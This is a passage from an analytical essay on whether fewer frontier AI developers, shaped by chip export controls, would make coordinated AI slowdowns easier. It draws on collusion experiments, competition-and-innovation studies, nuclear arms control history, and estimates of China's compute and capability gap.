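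Tacit collusion among sellers is the closest laboratory equivalent of an unspoken agreement among AI developers to go slowly. Economists have run many experiments to test what number of sellers can sustain it.

In *Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001), groups of two to five sellers chose how much to produce. Pairs managed some collusion, holding back output to raise the price. Groups of three tended to produce the Nash equilibrium quantity. Groups of four and five never colluded, and typically produced that quantity or more. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combined earlier studies with two new experiments on 368 people, and found that collusion fell from two sellers to three, and again from three to four.

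More time helps pairs of sellers collude, but not larger groups. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let sellers play for 1,200 periods. Pairs slowly became more collusive, but no group of four settled into lasting collusion.

Three leading American companies would be at the edge of what these experiments suggest is possible in silence. But a count of companies may be the wrong thing to look at. When an experimenter adds sellers to an ordinary market, the rewards for cooperating and for cheating change too. A common measure of the incentive to cooperate is

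(profit when all cooperate − profit in Nash equilibrium) ÷ (profit from cheating − profit when all cooperate)

*Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* (Hanaki and Masiliūnas, 2021) tested a standard market in which this ratio is 0.89 for two sellers and 0.64 for four, and pairs colluded more. When the researchers adjusted the profit formula so that the ratio was 0.64 for two, three and four sellers, average output no longer depended on the number of sellers.

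On this evidence, export controls would make a tacit slowdown easier only if they reduced what each remaining company could gain by cheating relative to what it would lose from a breakdown. In the standard market, fewer sellers means that both amounts fall, but the gain from cheating falls more. A bigger prize for the winner would instead raise the gain from cheating relative to the loss.

### What talking adds

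Competition law generally forbids firms to discuss prices, but a laboratory experiment can allow it. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, put 168 students at the University of Exeter into markets of two, four, six or eight sellers. Each seller named a price between 0 and 100, and the one with the lowest price served all 300 customers, at no cost to itself. If everyone charged 100, the sellers shared the largest possible profit, but a seller who cut its price to 99 while the others stayed at 100 took nearly all of it. In most sessions, the sellers played 29 periods without communicating, then another 24 with a minute of written chat before each.

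| Sellers | Average price in silence | Average price with chat | Average length of an agreement to charge 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 94 | 10.8 periods |
| 4 | 6 | 81 | 16.0 periods |
| 6 | 3 | 65 | 4.3 periods |
| 8 | 1 | 55 | 3.6 periods |

Letting sellers talk raised prices much more than reducing their number did. When sellers couldn't talk, cutting their number from eight to four raised the price by 5 points, while letting eight sellers talk raised it by 54. Among sellers who could talk, smaller groups still did better, but the effect was gradual. There were only six markets of each size, and with chat the only statistically significant difference between sizes was between two sellers and eight. The difference between six and four sellers, which is closest to what export controls might achieve, could be due to chance.

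The standard condition for tacit collusion fits these results poorly. From the twentieth period on, each game continued with a probability of five in six. With that probability as the discount factor, the condition allows cooperation to last among up to six sellers. Yet the price fell to 6 with four sellers who could not chat, and averaged 55 with eight who could. Players also have to find a common plan and believe that the others will follow it, and a minute of chat helped with both.

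Agreements that broke down were hard to repair, even with chat. Once the price had fallen below 99, groups of four got back to 100 in the next period only 9 per cent of the time, and groups of eight 1 per cent of the time. But chat kept prices higher even after it ended. Some groups of four chatted in the first part of the session and then played in silence. Their price in the silent part averaged 67, though it drifted down over time, compared with 6 in groups that had not yet talked. A control group that never talked averaged about 6 in its second part, so practice alone does not explain the difference.

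Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, repeated the comparison with two, four and six sellers who chose quantities instead of prices. Pairs again colluded without talking more easily than larger groups did. The researchers point out that firms that already do well without talking have less reason to form a cartel. Similarly, two AI companies might show some restraint without a formal agreement, while four would gain more from having one.

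These experiments are the most direct evidence for the claim that developers can agree more easily when there are fewer of them. They support the claim, but they also suggest that allowing developers to talk could matter more than removing a few competitors.

### Small stakes and private losses

The students in Exeter earned about £14 each, and those in Zurich earned the equivalent of $45 to $50. They had minutes to make decisions that a company might debate for months. Professionals may also behave differently from students. Hanaki and Masiliūnas mention an experiment in which pairs colluded more often than groups of three, but the difference was not significant among the managers who took part.

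Players also had much better information about their rivals than AI companies do. In the race experiment and in the Exeter markets, everyone saw after each round what their rivals had done. A seller who broke an agreement gained for one period before the others could respond. An AI company might hide for months that it had sped up its work, so the laboratory results probably overstate how well companies could keep an agreement without outside monitoring.

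In the race experiment, a setback cost only the careless winner its earnings, whereas an AI catastrophe could ruin careful companies as well. The payoffs of the 60 per cent group show how a shared danger might change behaviour. If a setback to either player wiped out both players' earnings, and setbacks struck independently, a player facing a rival who always chose Unsafe would expect about 9 points more from always choosing Unsafe than from always choosing Safe. Under the actual rules the difference was 22 points. A shared danger would therefore give players less reason to follow a careless rival. But it would not reduce the temptation to be the first to cut corners, since one Unsafe round against a careful rival would still earn 103 points instead of 59.

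## Evidence from processors, disk drives and nuclear weapons

Makers of processors and disk drives compete for billions of dollars, and the nuclear powers believed their survival was at risk, so the stakes were far higher than in laboratory experiments. But each history happened only once. Economists address this by comparing many industries, or by modelling one industry closely enough to estimate what would have happened without a particular competitor.

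### Patents and profit margins in British industry

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, compared 17 British industries between 1973 and 1994, using data on 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange. They measured innovation by the average number of patents per company, weighted by how often later patents cited them. They measured competition as one minus the average profit margin after the cost of capital, so 1 means that companies earn nothing beyond their costs and 0.9 means a margin of 10 per cent. This measure does not depend on the number of companies. It also does not use shares of the British market, which would have been misleading because many of the companies sold abroad.

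As competition increased, patents first rose and then fell, in the inverted U that the step-by-step theory of innovation allows. The fitted curve peaks at a profit margin of about 5 per cent. Compared with an industry at the peak, one with a 10 per cent margin produces 36 per cent fewer weighted patents, and one with a 1 per cent margin 31 per cent fewer.

Innovation can also affect competition, because a successful inventor may gain the power to charge more. To allow for this, Aghion and colleagues used changes in competition that had little to do with innovation, such as the Thatcher government's privatisations and the European single market, and still found a curve of the same shape.

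They also measured how far each company's productivity fell below the best in its industry. Where companies had similar productivity, they patented more at every level of competition, and the inverted U was steeper, meaning that their patenting reacted more strongly to changes in competition. This supports the tempo objection. But the effect of excluding Chinese AI developers would then depend on what happened to American companies' margins. If margins rose from a very low level, these companies would move towards the peak of the curve and speed up, but a rise from an already comfortable level would slow them down.

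Researchers looking for the same curve elsewhere have found different shapes. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation among listed American manufacturers, although a 2011 draft reported a positive one. Correa Allamand and Ornaghi (2014) found faster technological progress in more competitive American industries. Correa (2012), in *Innovation and competition: An unstable relationship*, re-examined the British data and found a positive relationship up to 1982 and none afterwards.

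Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, list studies of South Africa, Switzerland, the Netherlands and France that support the inverted U, and studies of Sweden and Japan that question it. They judge that it has held up "reasonably well", and that more competition usually goes with more innovation. Griffith was one of the researchers who first reported the curve.

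The statistician Andrew Gelman reanalysed the original data in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"* (2025), using a curve that could level off instead of falling. He still found a rise followed by a fall, with a probability above 99 per cent. However, this result assumes that the curve has the same shape in every industry, from furniture to telecommunications. An earlier version, *Reanalysis of "Competition and Innovation"* (2025), reported that the curve explains very little of the variation in patents. It is therefore a poor guide to where AI companies stand.

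Two studies in Griffith and Van Reenen's survey looked at specific interventions by competition authorities. One found that innovation rose substantially after the US government broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T. The other, on prosecuted American cartels, found more innovation while the cartels were operating than after the authorities ended them, probably because higher profits paid for research. AI companies that agreed not to undercut each other's prices might therefore develop new models faster, so an agreement meant to slow them down would have to limit development itself.

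### Intel without AMD

*Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) covers a period when Intel and AMD sold 95 per cent of the processors in personal computers. Between 1993 and 2004, the speed of new processors on standard tests doubled about every seven quarters. These tests measure progress more directly than patents do.

To estimate what Intel would have done alone, Goettler and Gordon built a model of the market in three-month steps:

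1. Each company sets a price and a research budget. More research gives it a better chance of moving up one step in quality, and a company that is behind advances more easily because it can learn from the leader.
2. Buyers compare the new processors with the ones they own, and decide whether to upgrade now or wait.
3. The researchers adjust the buyers' preferences and the productivity of each company's research until simulated prices, market shares and progress match the real averages.
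4. They solve the model again without AMD, as if it had never existed.

| Market | Quality steps per quarter | Difference from the actual market |
|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | 0.599 | |
| Intel alone | 0.624 | 4% faster |
| Two companies as strong as Intel | 0.501 | 16% slower |

Intel would have innovated slightly faster without its only serious rival. Processors don't wear out, and 82 per cent of computer purchases in 2004 were replacements, so a monopolist would have had to compete with its own old chips. It could also have charged about 50 per cent more, which would have made each improvement more profitable. But to innovate faster, Intel alone would have spent about $1.7 billion a quarter on research, twice as much as the two companies together.

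The result for two equally strong companies conflicts with the tempo objection. Intense price competition would have left each with little to gain from a better chip. In this version of the model, the leader even slows down as its rival catches up, because each company learns from the other and expects to regain a lost lead. Frontier AI developers also overtake one another often, so losing first place may alarm them less than it would in the simpler race models.

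Goettler and Gordon also estimated what would happen if Intel could shut AMD out of part of the market. Progress would have been fastest if AMD could not reach half of the customers, at 4.8 per cent above the actual rate. Partly excluding a competitor would therefore have sped up the industry, which is what critics of export controls fear. But the effect was small and came from higher profits, with no transfer of AMD's resources to Intel.

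The direction of these results depends on the customers. In the economic model, Intel would have innovated more slowly as a monopolist than with AMD as a rival if enough people had been buying their first computer, or if buyers had cared a lot about quality and little about price. AI companies mostly rent out access to their models, so they don't have to persuade customers to replace an old model they own. AI also has many new customers, so it is probably closer to the conditions under which a competitor speeds up progress.

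A long lead can also make the leader slow down. When Goettler and Gordon assumed that two equal companies learned nothing from each other, one eventually fell seven steps behind and gave up, and the leader's progress dropped below 0.5 steps a quarter. This scenario was theoretical, and few AI developers are so well protected from imitation. Distillation and leaks help followers keep competing, which removes the leader's reason to slow down.

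### Disk drives, from a dozen makers to three

The hard-disk industry shrank from about a dozen manufacturers to three in 20 years, mostly through mergers. *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2020) uses this history to study how the number of companies affects innovation.

The researchers inferred each company's costs from its behaviour. Disk drives from different makers were nearly identical, so a company that sold more presumably produced more cheaply. If companies often merged for a small gain in profit, merging could not have cost them much. The researchers used the same reasoning to estimate the costs of investing and entering the market. With these costs, they could calculate what each company would do under a different merger policy, working backwards from an assumed end of the industry in 2025.

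Igami and Uetake published the results below in slides in 2019. Each policy blocks all mergers once the number of companies has fallen to a given threshold. A threshold of three is close to American practice. Between 1996 and 2011, regulators blocked a third of the high-tech mergers that would have reduced four companies to three, and all those that would have left two or one.

| Regulators block mergers at | Average number of companies | Total innovations |
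|---|---|---|
| One company (all mergers allowed) | 5.80 | 45.5 |
| Two | 6.12 | 47.8 |
| Three | 6.24 | 48.8 |
| Four | 6.32 | 49.4 |
| Six | 6.46 | 50.5 |

Allowing every merger reduces innovation by 7 per cent compared with a threshold of three companies, while a threshold of six raises it by 3 per cent. Total innovation divided by the average number of companies is about 7.8 under every policy, so the policies mainly changed how many companies invested rather than how often each one did. But they changed the number of companies only slightly, because more of the weak companies closed when regulators blocked more mergers.

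The number of competitors affects innovation most when it is very small. Igami and Uetake reported in a 2016 draft that a company's incentive to innovate rises steeply as the number of companies goes from one to three, and they explained on the LSE's business blog that it levels off beyond four or five. A strong company hardly cares whether a thirteenth competitor survives, and a weak one expects to leave the industry anyway. If AI followed this pattern, going from six frontier developers to three would slow each remaining developer only a little, much less than going from three to one.

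In this model, an innovation is an upgrade to one company's factories that makes the company more productive. About every year, the industry also doubled the amount of data that fits on a disk, and Igami and Uetake took this trend as given. Their results therefore concern how quickly companies improved relative to the trend, and don't show whether having fewer companies would have slowed it. A slowdown in AI is meant to change the equivalent trend.

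Bennato, Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Mergers and Innovation*, studied the last mergers, which reduced five disk makers to three in 2011 and 2012. Seagate then spent more on research, obtained more patents and launched more products, and its storage cost users less. The results for Western Digital were mixed. Other events may have contributed to these changes, because sales of disk drives had begun to fall as solid-state drives spread, and the Chinese authorities had attached conditions to two of the mergers. Still, the mergers did not bring a general slowdown in innovation.

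### Keeping nuclear weapons scarce

Nuclear export controls, like AI chip controls, are meant to limit the number of competitors by denying them a physical input. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are much harder to obtain than a design for a nuclear bomb. The plants that make these materials are expensive and need specialised equipment, which for decades only a few countries could supply. Secrecy about bomb design was a smaller barrier. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no access to secret information to design a bomb, and they produced a credible design within about three years.

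In 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agreed on common conditions for selling nuclear equipment. Under American pressure, South Korea gave up a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, and France later abandoned a similar sale to Pakistan.

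Pakistan built a nuclear bomb despite export controls. The engineer A. Q. Khan had worked for a contractor in the Netherlands and brought home designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Pakistani buyers then obtained many of the parts from European companies. Pakistan tested its weapons in 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Supplier controls delayed determined governments by years and made them spend a great deal of money, but did not always stop them. Many other countries had little interest in building a bomb. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection, and nearly every country without nuclear weapons eventually promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 not to acquire them. It is therefore hard to say how much supplier controls alone limited the spread of nuclear weapons. The controls on AI chips lack similar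 support, because China has not promised to stay away from the frontier and has strong reasons to reach it.

### Two large arsenals

Denial did not prevent the most important rivalry. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, with the help of spies in the American programme. For the next four decades, these two countries owned nearly all the world's nuclear weapons. The table shows approximate warhead numbers. The American figures up to 1986 come from declassified records, and the rest are estimates by outside experts.

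| Year | United States | Soviet Union, later Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 300 | 5 |
| 1960 | 18,600 | 1,600 |
| 1970 | 26,000 | 12,000 |
| 1980 | 24,000 | 30,000 |
| 1986 | 23,000 | 40,000 |
| 2025 | 3,700 | 4,300 |

During the 1950s the American nuclear stockpile grew by an average of five warheads a day, even though it was always at least eight times as large as the Soviet one. The United States did not use its lead to slow down, so a lead in AI may not make its holder cautious either. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967 and then fell while the Soviet Union was still catching up, which does not fit the idea that rivals race hardest when they are level.

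Most of the American nuclear build-up came before the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so these controls cannot have caused it. But the case shows that an arms race needs only two participants.

### Treaties between two main parties

The two governments also negotiated limits. In 1972 they froze the number of their long-range missile launchers and restricted defences against missiles. A 1987 treaty eliminated nearly 2,700 shorter-range missiles, and a 1991 treaty limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads under agreed counting rules. New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads.

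Having two main parties made these treaties easier to design. Britain, France and China together had fewer than 1,000 warheads in 1986, compared with more than 60,000 in the American and Soviet arsenals. Soviet negotiators often asked to include the British and French weapons, but could give way because those arsenals were comparatively small. Equal limits can also satisfy both countries in a two-party agreement. Among three countries, equal limits fail if each insists on having as many weapons as the other two combined, because each would then want twice the limit.

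Negotiations with more parties were less successful. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. France and China refused to join and continued such tests, France until 1974 and China until 1980. In 2020 the United States wanted China to join talks on a successor to New START, but China, whose arsenal was much smaller, declined. New START expired in February 2026.

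A small number of parties was not enough to produce an agreement on nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union were already the two leading nuclear powers in 1950, when both were starting to build up their arsenals, but they accepted the first limits on long-range missiles only in 1972, after an intense arms race. By then, satellites could count missile silos, the Soviet Union had roughly caught up, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had shown both governments how close they could come to war. Having fewer AI developers would likewise make an agreement easier to negotiate, but it would not give them a reason to want one.

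### How far these cases apply to AI

Economists usually treat faster innovation as a benefit. In Goettler and Gordon's model, the best pace for society is 45 per cent faster than the one Intel and AMD achieved. If a monopoly holds back innovation, that is normally an argument against mergers, but people who want AI to slow down must count it in the monopoly's favour.

Disk drives posed no shared danger, because a careless manufacturer might lose its customers' data and its own reputation but could not ruin Seagate and Western Digital as well. Neither the processor industry nor the disk drive industry therefore shows whether companies take fewer precautions when a rival is close, or would slow down for fear of a common disaster. The British study has the same limitation, since patents measure how much companies invent, not how carefully they test their inventions.

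Mergers also remove competitors in a different way from export controls. When Seagate bought Samsung's disk business, it acquired the patents, and Samsung stopped making disk drives. A Chinese AI company that cannot buy American chips keeps its engineers and methods, and can look for other chips. The disk-drive results come from an industry that competitors left, so they are a better guide to a merger of two American AI companies than to the exclusion of a Chinese one.

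Nuclear weapons pose a shared danger, but an advantage in them differs in value from an advantage in AI. Once each side could destroy the other even after suffering an attack, another thousand warheads changed little, so each side gave up little by accepting a limit on their number. A government that expects the most advanced AI to give it lasting superiority would have much more to lose from a limit.

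Nuclear forces are also easier to count. The 1972 agreement limited launchers because satellites could see silos and submarines under construction. It did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and both countries fitted several to one missile, so the number of warheads on their long-range missiles rose several-fold during the 1970s. Better algorithms could undermine a limit on AI chips in a similar way. If algorithms improve fourfold a year, as Amodei estimates, a fixed stock of chips could after two years train models that would once have needed 16 times as many. Later nuclear treaties added data exchanges and inspections of individual missiles. For AI, the closest equivalent would be inspectors inside data centres who could check what the chips were training.

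The history of biological weapons suggests what can happen without such checks. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the year of their first missile agreement. The convention had no inspection system, and a laboratory that makes weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing, and the Russian government admitted this only in 1992.

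## Whether export controls have kept the number of frontier developers small

American companies own most of the world's AI chips and have built all of the most advanced models. This fits the first claim of the few-actors argument, that denying chips keeps some developers off the frontier. But the number of Chinese developers a few months behind the frontier has grown since the controls began, and countries outside the US that can buy chips freely have hardly any frontier developers.

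### Who has the chips

Researchers measure the combined computing power of different AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match it. The AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026), put world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, up 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. In an earlier count of large clusters only, Epoch AI found that as of May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of their performance and China had 15 per cent, while Germany, Japan and France played marginal roles. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at around 11 per cent, measured by electrical power.

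Ownership of AI compute is even more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI rents most of its computing power from companies like these. Its capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

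### The count by year

In the table below, a developer counts as leading if it had the best model in at least one major area during the year. A Chinese developer counts as near the frontier if its best model was within about a year of the leader's. Both columns involve judgement, so another analyst might add or drop a name.

| Year | Leading developers (all American) | Chinese developers near the frontier |
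|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI | None |
| 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | DeepSeek, Alibaba |
| 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu |
| 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu, ByteDance |

Other evidence also suggests that China's AI sector is growing. The latest AI Index lists 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China, up from 40 and 15 in the previous edition (Caixin Global, 2026). CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, saw "growing depth" in China's AI sector when it evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American labs with a changing group of dozens in China.

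The controls have not reduced the number of developers near the frontier. That number might have grown faster without them, and a Chinese developer might have taken the lead.

### Why training compute is a poor guide

Regulators and analysts often identify frontier developers by the size of their training runs, commonly using a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than that. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish added that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site IT之家. McCandlish also said that a 10²⁶ threshold would miss some capable models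 and that Anthropic now recommends 10²⁵.

A count based on training compute can also include too many developers, because a company may use a lot of compute to train a mediocre model. The world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, belongs to SpaceX, whose xAI division is not among the three leaders of 2026. Such a count may also miss developers whose smaller models perform well. Stanford HAI mentions an open model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, that performs comparably to xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

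Kaplan's disclosure also bears on what chip controls can prevent. The online commenter backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure covers all of training, including reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on graded tasks. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 20,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ operations in a little under five months. By Epoch AI's median estimate, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 1 per cent of its stock would be enough for such a run. Anthropic's largest models may have needed more computation, as a reply to the same post points out.

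A shortage of chips can still hold a company back, because developers need compute for experiments as well as for the final training run. Anthropic's researchers can try many ideas and discard most of them, while a company with fewer chips must choose its experiments more carefully. In its May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic argued that better algorithms do not replace compute, because finding them takes a lot of compute. It also said that most gains in capability had historically come from simply using more compute. McCandlish's different account of the recent gains makes chip denial look like a weaker tool than the paper suggested.

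### How far behind the Chinese models are

| Source | Date | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, index of many tests | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI, its own tests | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek, tests it selected | April 2026 | About 2 months |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | "At least several months" |

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American.

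CAISI (2026) estimated the eight-month gap when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated. Its method comes from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model succeeds with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(δ − θ))

A computer program finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI reports ability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time. DeepSeek V4 was roughly level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

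The choice of tests explains most of the disagreement between CAISI and DeepSeek. DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent on one set of mathematics competition problems, but on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. Developers can prepare their models for published tests, deliberately or not, and a test on which both models score near the maximum cannot show which is stronger. CAISI is part of a government that wants the controls to work, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results.

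Several widely quoted figures give the gap as a percentage. Business Today (2026) quotes the AI Index's statement that the gap "has effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7 per cent ahead in March. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. The state-owned newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave around 3 per cent in October. These percentages are a poor guide to the gap in time, because they depend on the scale used. For the same two models, CAISI's results give a gap of zero on the mathematics problems and 34 percentage points on PortBench.

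In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that a gap measured in months depends on which American model it is counted from. Scores jump with each new release, so a follower's score usually falls between those of two earlier American models. The gap looks longer when counted from the weaker model and shorter when counted from the stronger one. For this reason, scaling01 prefers to fit a trend line to each country's models and compare the lines.

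Even within Epoch AI's data, the estimated lag of open-weight models can vary considerably with the method. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January 2026. Epoch AI also found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier rose by 14 points a year. At that rate, 8 points would correspond to a lag of about seven months. Faster progress in 2026 could account for part of the difference.

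The gap also varies by subject. In July 2026 the British and American governments' testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, examined the hacking abilities of Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, those American models ran code of their choice on the target in about 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 never did. Kimi K3 did outperform Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which had topped a programming ranking a month earlier.

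A lead of seven or eight months is therefore a reasonable central estimate for the first half of 2026, with a wider lead in hacking and a narrower one in mathematics. The lead may have grown since then. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

### Smuggled and rented chips

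Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of all the compute in the country. Trade records provide a partial check on this estimate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. US prosecutors have also charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

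Amodei's figure of a fourfold yearly gain in efficiency allows a rough estimate of how much the smuggled chips help China's developers. If a third of China's compute disappeared, they would fall back by log 1.5 ÷ log 4 of a year, or three and a half months. The low and high estimates of smuggling imply setbacks of about two and seven months. These figures assume that the smuggled chips are as useful to developers as the rest, and that all of a country's chips contribute to its best models.

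Chinese developers can also train on chips outside China. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. The November 2026 rule on remote access sets a limit equivalent to roughly 760 H200s. On that many chips, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about ten years, and one of 10²⁵ about a year. The rule would therefore stop most serious training at data centres that obey it and have no licence. It is too recent to have affected any of the measurements above.

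### Distillation and Chinese-made chips

Chinese developers can also save compute through distillation, which means training on the outputs of American models. Anthropic's report of 16 million exchanges through fraudulent accounts shows that distillation happens on a large scale, but not how much capability it adds. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into what is homegrown and what comes from the United States through smuggling, distillation, espionage and other routes. They focus on distillation in particular because its influence may be large and American companies could do something about it. Export controls limit distillation only indirectly, since a developer needs some compute to distil effectively.

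Chips made in China contribute much less than smuggled ones. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. The main shortage is in high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory, Huawei's output, already under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028. It also calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own usable supply of memory that year, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

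Chinese chips are also harder to use. Epoch AI describes their software as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* counts 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025, of which only two were trained on Chinese chips. That may be changing, as the delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim.

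The controls on chipmaking machines probably explain much of this weakness. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) suggests that if the Dutch government had let SMIC receive its first extreme-ultraviolet machine in 2019, SMIC would probably have bought many more and might have become the largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC. In reality, the US commerce secretary expected Huawei to make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. China legally imported about a million weakened Nvidia chips in 2024. Until that year, Huawei also obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through a shell company.

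### Countries that can buy chips freely

France, Japan and the United Kingdom have been able to buy Nvidia's best chips throughout this period, and none has a company among the three leaders. France's Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, less than 1 per cent of the $285.9 billion of private AI investment that the AI Index reports for the United States. SoftBank, a large Japanese investor in AI, has put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain has the talent, but Google has owned the company since 2014 and provides its chips.

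Capital and scale would keep the leading group small even if the United States let anyone buy its chips. A frontier developer needs billions of dollars a year before it has a product to sell, and later needs enough customers to pay for the next model. The leaders also attract researchers who want to work with the most compute. Epoch AI thinks the top developers may take a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years, which would make entry even harder.

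China resembles the United States more than it resembles France. Its large internet companies can pay for chips with profits from their other businesses, and it produces 41 per cent of top papers, according to Caixin Global's summary of the AI Index. Companies had applied for licences to send China 3.4 million American chips by November 2026, well over its stock at the end of 2025. The controls leave no comparable demand unmet in France. It is therefore plausible that American controls hold back Chinese developers, but they cannot explain why France and Japan lack a frontier developer.

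Even with unrestricted access to chips, the smaller Chinese developers would probably have bought far fewer than their American competitors because they had less money. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

### What Chinese developers say

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on advanced chips. AI Frontiers, which quotes him, reports that he has repeatedly called access to chips his greatest challenge. Wang Qi, a senior Tencent Cloud executive, suggested in 2025 that a shortage of advanced chips could slow the adoption of AI by making models scarcer or more expensive to run. DeepSeek had restricted access to its service after releasing R1, presumably because it could not meet demand. eWeek's *Chinese Tech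 Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (January 2026) reported similar caution about China's prospects.

Executives at Chinese AI companies have reasons to blame a shortage of chips. Doing so excuses a weaker model without criticising the company's researchers, and it may help persuade the American and Chinese governments to allow more imports. But the companies have also spent money on renting data centres abroad and seeking licences, which suggests that the shortage is real. Chinese officials and state media, by contrast, have an incentive to say that the controls have failed.

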